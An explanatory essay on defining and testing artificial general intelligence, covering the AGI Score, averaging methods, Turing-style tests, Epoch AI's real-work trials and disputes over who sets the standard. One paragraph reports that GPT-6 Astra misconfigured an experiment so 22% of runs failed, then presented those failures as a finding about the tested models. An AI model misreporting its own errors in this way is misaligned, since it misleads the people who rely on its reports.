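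The human standard is also clearer, since it is one well-educated adult rather than a combination of the best specialists in every field. But a score of 100% requires mastery of every ability on the list, and many well-educated people would presumably lose marks in calculus or musical judgement.

The list also includes a small test of resemblance to humans, since part of the auditory score depends on speaking in a natural-sounding voice. If this rule is taken literally, a system with every other ability could not reach 100% if its voice was flat, although nobody would think it less intelligent for that.

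GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is more serious. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to amnesia, because the model does not keep learning from one conversation to the next. Developers compensate by giving the model more text to read each time, such as a whole collection of program files. The researchers call this workaround a "capability contortion" and argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

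This bears on Astra's two scores. Preserving the model's reasoning was enough for a single puzzle, but that doesn't show that Astra could remember on Thursday what a supervisor explained on Monday. The Turing-AGI Test would test whether it could.

Astra has no official AGI Score. In August 2026, shortly before Astra came out, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can grade a newer model using the published descriptions, and others can judge whether the scores are reasonable. This approach is inexpensive, but two graders who choose different questions may get different scores.

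### Why the slowest item sets the date

A list that a system must complete in full gives a date for AGI that depends entirely on the last item. Take an imaginary list with four conditions:

| Condition | Year in which a system first meets it |
|---|---|
| Answer exam questions | 2025 |
| Solve programming problems | 2026 |
| Hold a two-hour conversation | 2028 |
| Assemble a model car | 2033 |

Under this definition, AGI arrives in 2033, and it would still arrive then if researchers had met the first three conditions two years earlier. If a better robot hand let the system assemble the car in 2029, AGI would arrive four years earlier, even though the system's reasoning had not changed. A definition that required any three of the four conditions would put the date at 2028.

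Uncertainty pushes the date back further, so a forecast for the full list should usually be later than the forecast for any single condition on it. Suppose each of the four conditions independently has a 50% chance of being met by 2030. The chance that all four are met by then is about 6%, and it reaches 50% only when the chance for each condition reaches about 84%. The effect is smaller in practice because real conditions are not independent, since better models help with several at once.

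Averages can hide a complete failure. A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage would have an AGI Score of 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing all ten scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. The method uses a family of averages, with a number *p* that controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

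average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for each ability. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and as *p* approaches −∞, the result approaches the lowest score. For a system that scores 100% in one ability and 25% in another, the result is 62.5% when *p* is 1, approaches 50% as *p* approaches 0, is 40% when *p* is −1, and approaches 25% as *p* approaches −∞.

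Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5 from 58% (an earlier rounding of the same scores) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. The lower figures better reflect how uneven the models were, but stopping at −1 is a choice that doesn't follow from anything about intelligence. The zero in the table shows what GPT-5 couldn't do more clearly than either total.

A definition can also explicitly allow a few failures. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality, as AGI Society reports. This rule keeps the two tasks that take AI longest to master from delaying the verdict, but a system could pass while failing at something important.

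### Testing systems on real work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Because the definition says "most", a system could meet it even if humans were still better at one difficult job. But someone still has to decide whether to count jobs, hours or wages, and whether to include physical work.

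OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Brockman's personal view that AGI had arrived therefore had no result from the company's most relevant test to support it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test closer to a work trial. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. They tested six models on 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

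The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues do not take this to mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation. Any of the outputs would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it, and someone would have had to find and correct each mistake. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

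In a pilot experiment, Astra had to test other models, but it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up might have believed it. A multiple-choice benchmark would be unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake, because its organisers have already designed the experiment.

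The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. When Fable 5.1 had to copy Epoch's graphic style from examples, it crammed too much information into one chart, while a human designer produced a simple one.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and this makes AI look slightly worse. Epoch has since partly automated that step. If every task counts equally, restoring the task with full marks would raise Fable's average by only about three percentage points. But if an organisation keeps removing the tasks AI can do, its test will always be left with tasks AI fails.

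A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six newer models and reported that none met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. The results come from one small research organisation, which set the tasks and marked the answers itself. They show that leading models cannot yet replace its staff unsupervised, but not how the same models would do at a different employer, such as an insurance company.

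Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reached a similar verdict from personal use. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He says the remaining gaps are harder to describe than before because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. If he is right, trick questions will reveal fewer of these gaps than a week of work would.

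### The tests side by side

The table compares the main proposals. Metaculus's column refers to the stricter of its two definitions.

| | Strong Turing Test | Turing-AGI Test | AGI Score | Metaculus's general AI | Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human standard | An expert | A skilled professional | A well-educated adult | Differs by condition | Epoch's employees |
| Are the tasks known in advance? | No | No | The kinds of task, but not the exact questions | Mostly | The kinds of task |
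| What people can game | Judges' taste for polished answers | An easy choice of job, or hidden human help | An easy choice of questions | Published questions, or repeated attempts | Easy requirements that raise the average |
| What a pass leaves untested | Learning over several days | Other jobs and physical work | Physical skills and specialised work | Learning over several days | Work elsewhere |
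| Main cost | Experts' time | Days of work for each job | Grading many small tasks | The robot and the Turing test | Skilled staff to mark the work |
| Who decides | The judges | The judge | Anyone who grades it | Usually Metaculus's administrators | Epoch's staff |

Letting judges ask anything makes it harder to prepare for the exact questions, but no harder to prepare for the judges' expectations. *The flawed Turing test* applies Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a measure to make decisions, the more others will distort what it measures. GPT-4.5's slang-using persona is a small example, because its designers had a good idea of what judges find human even though they did not know what the judges would ask.

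Fixed lists of questions are easier to repeat than open questioning. Two laboratories can run the same list on the same model and, if their results differ, look for the cause. As Astra's two scores show, they need to specify the harness as well as the questions. When judges choose their own questions, a different result may only mean that one judge was stricter.

Organisers could combine the advantages of these methods by fixing the rules in advance and keeping the tasks secret. They would publish the number of jobs, the human comparison group, the harness and the pass mark before the test, then let several judges choose the jobs in secret. Afterwards, they could release the tasks so that others could check the marking. Each set of tasks could be used only once, which would make the test expensive, but companies that spend billions of dollars on AI could easily afford it.

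The Turing-AGI Test would also need to guard against hidden human help, an old problem with robot demonstrations. Over several days of remote work, a company could secretly have a person take over the difficult parts, so the organisers would need to control the computers or inspect their records.

### Who gets to decide

Different definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same evidence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper compares six positions:

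- Definitions based on performance supported the claim.
- Google DeepMind's levels, which grade systems by both depth and breadth, did not. They placed the leading language models at "emerging AGI", the first rung.
- The ten-ability definition did not, because of the gaps in the models' abilities.
- Definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, the approach behind ARC-AGI, did not.
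- Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers.
- Sceptics of the whole concept refused to give a yes or no.

One person chose and scored the definitions, and the evidence predates Astra, which did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than earlier models. But the disagreement remains, because anyone defining general intelligence still has to decide whether Astra's puzzle scores matter more than its failures at Epoch.

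Aguilera Briones therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who can change the threshold. NVIDIA sells the chips that AI companies use, and Brockman is president of the company that made Astra. Their interests are a good reason to want someone else to run the test, though having those interests doesn't make them wrong.

Money can depend on whether a system counts as AGI. Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft updated in October 2025, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts has to verify the declaration. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel would decide. The panel would be in a much stronger position if it agreed on its tests before the declaration,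 because afterwards everyone would know who each test favoured.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. A Scientific American article cites a friend of its writer who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people protect their sense of being special by downgrading each ability that machines acquire. Chess seemed to require real thought until a computer beat the world champion in 1997, after which it seemed more like calculation.

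Sceptics can reply that the old tests were evidence of general intelligence, not definitions of it. People expected a machine that played chess well to be good at other things too, because people who play chess well usually are. Deep Blue won at chess but could do almost nothing else, so its victory showed that chess was a poor test. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the same point about exams. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do many other things that a machine with the same score cannot.

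This is a good reply, but a sceptic can use it after every success and never have to admit that a machine is intelligent. It is more convincing when someone states a test's limits in advance. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard for Astra. However, it plans to replace each test that AI masters with a harder one, to measure whatever gap remains. That is useful for research, but it gives developers no final target.

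The other reply is that definitions of general intelligence have also become easier to meet. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Mitchell notes that when robots continued to struggle with physical objects, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and covered only what a person can do at a computer. Ng accuses businesses of lowering the standard so they can promise AGI within a few quarters.

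*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a recent publication by the consultancy Forrester, divides AGI into four stages. The first is a system that acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Such a system may be a very useful product, but because it is confined to one domain and supervised by a person, it lacks the generality that the term "AGI" was coined to describe.

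Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their definition partly to stop these arguments, since they regard AGI as a "constantly moving goalpost". Publishing the ten abilities and their weights prevents some changes to the standard. But graders may choose new questions as better tests appear, and a hard enough set would raise the standard without changing the definition. Graders could limit this by giving each new set to a sample of well-educated adults and publishing the results.

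Marcus and Brundage's list avoids the problem more simply. When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus answered with the ten tasks he and Brundage had already proposed. People may reasonably think the tasks are too hard or badly chosen, but they cannot say he invented them to exclude Astra.
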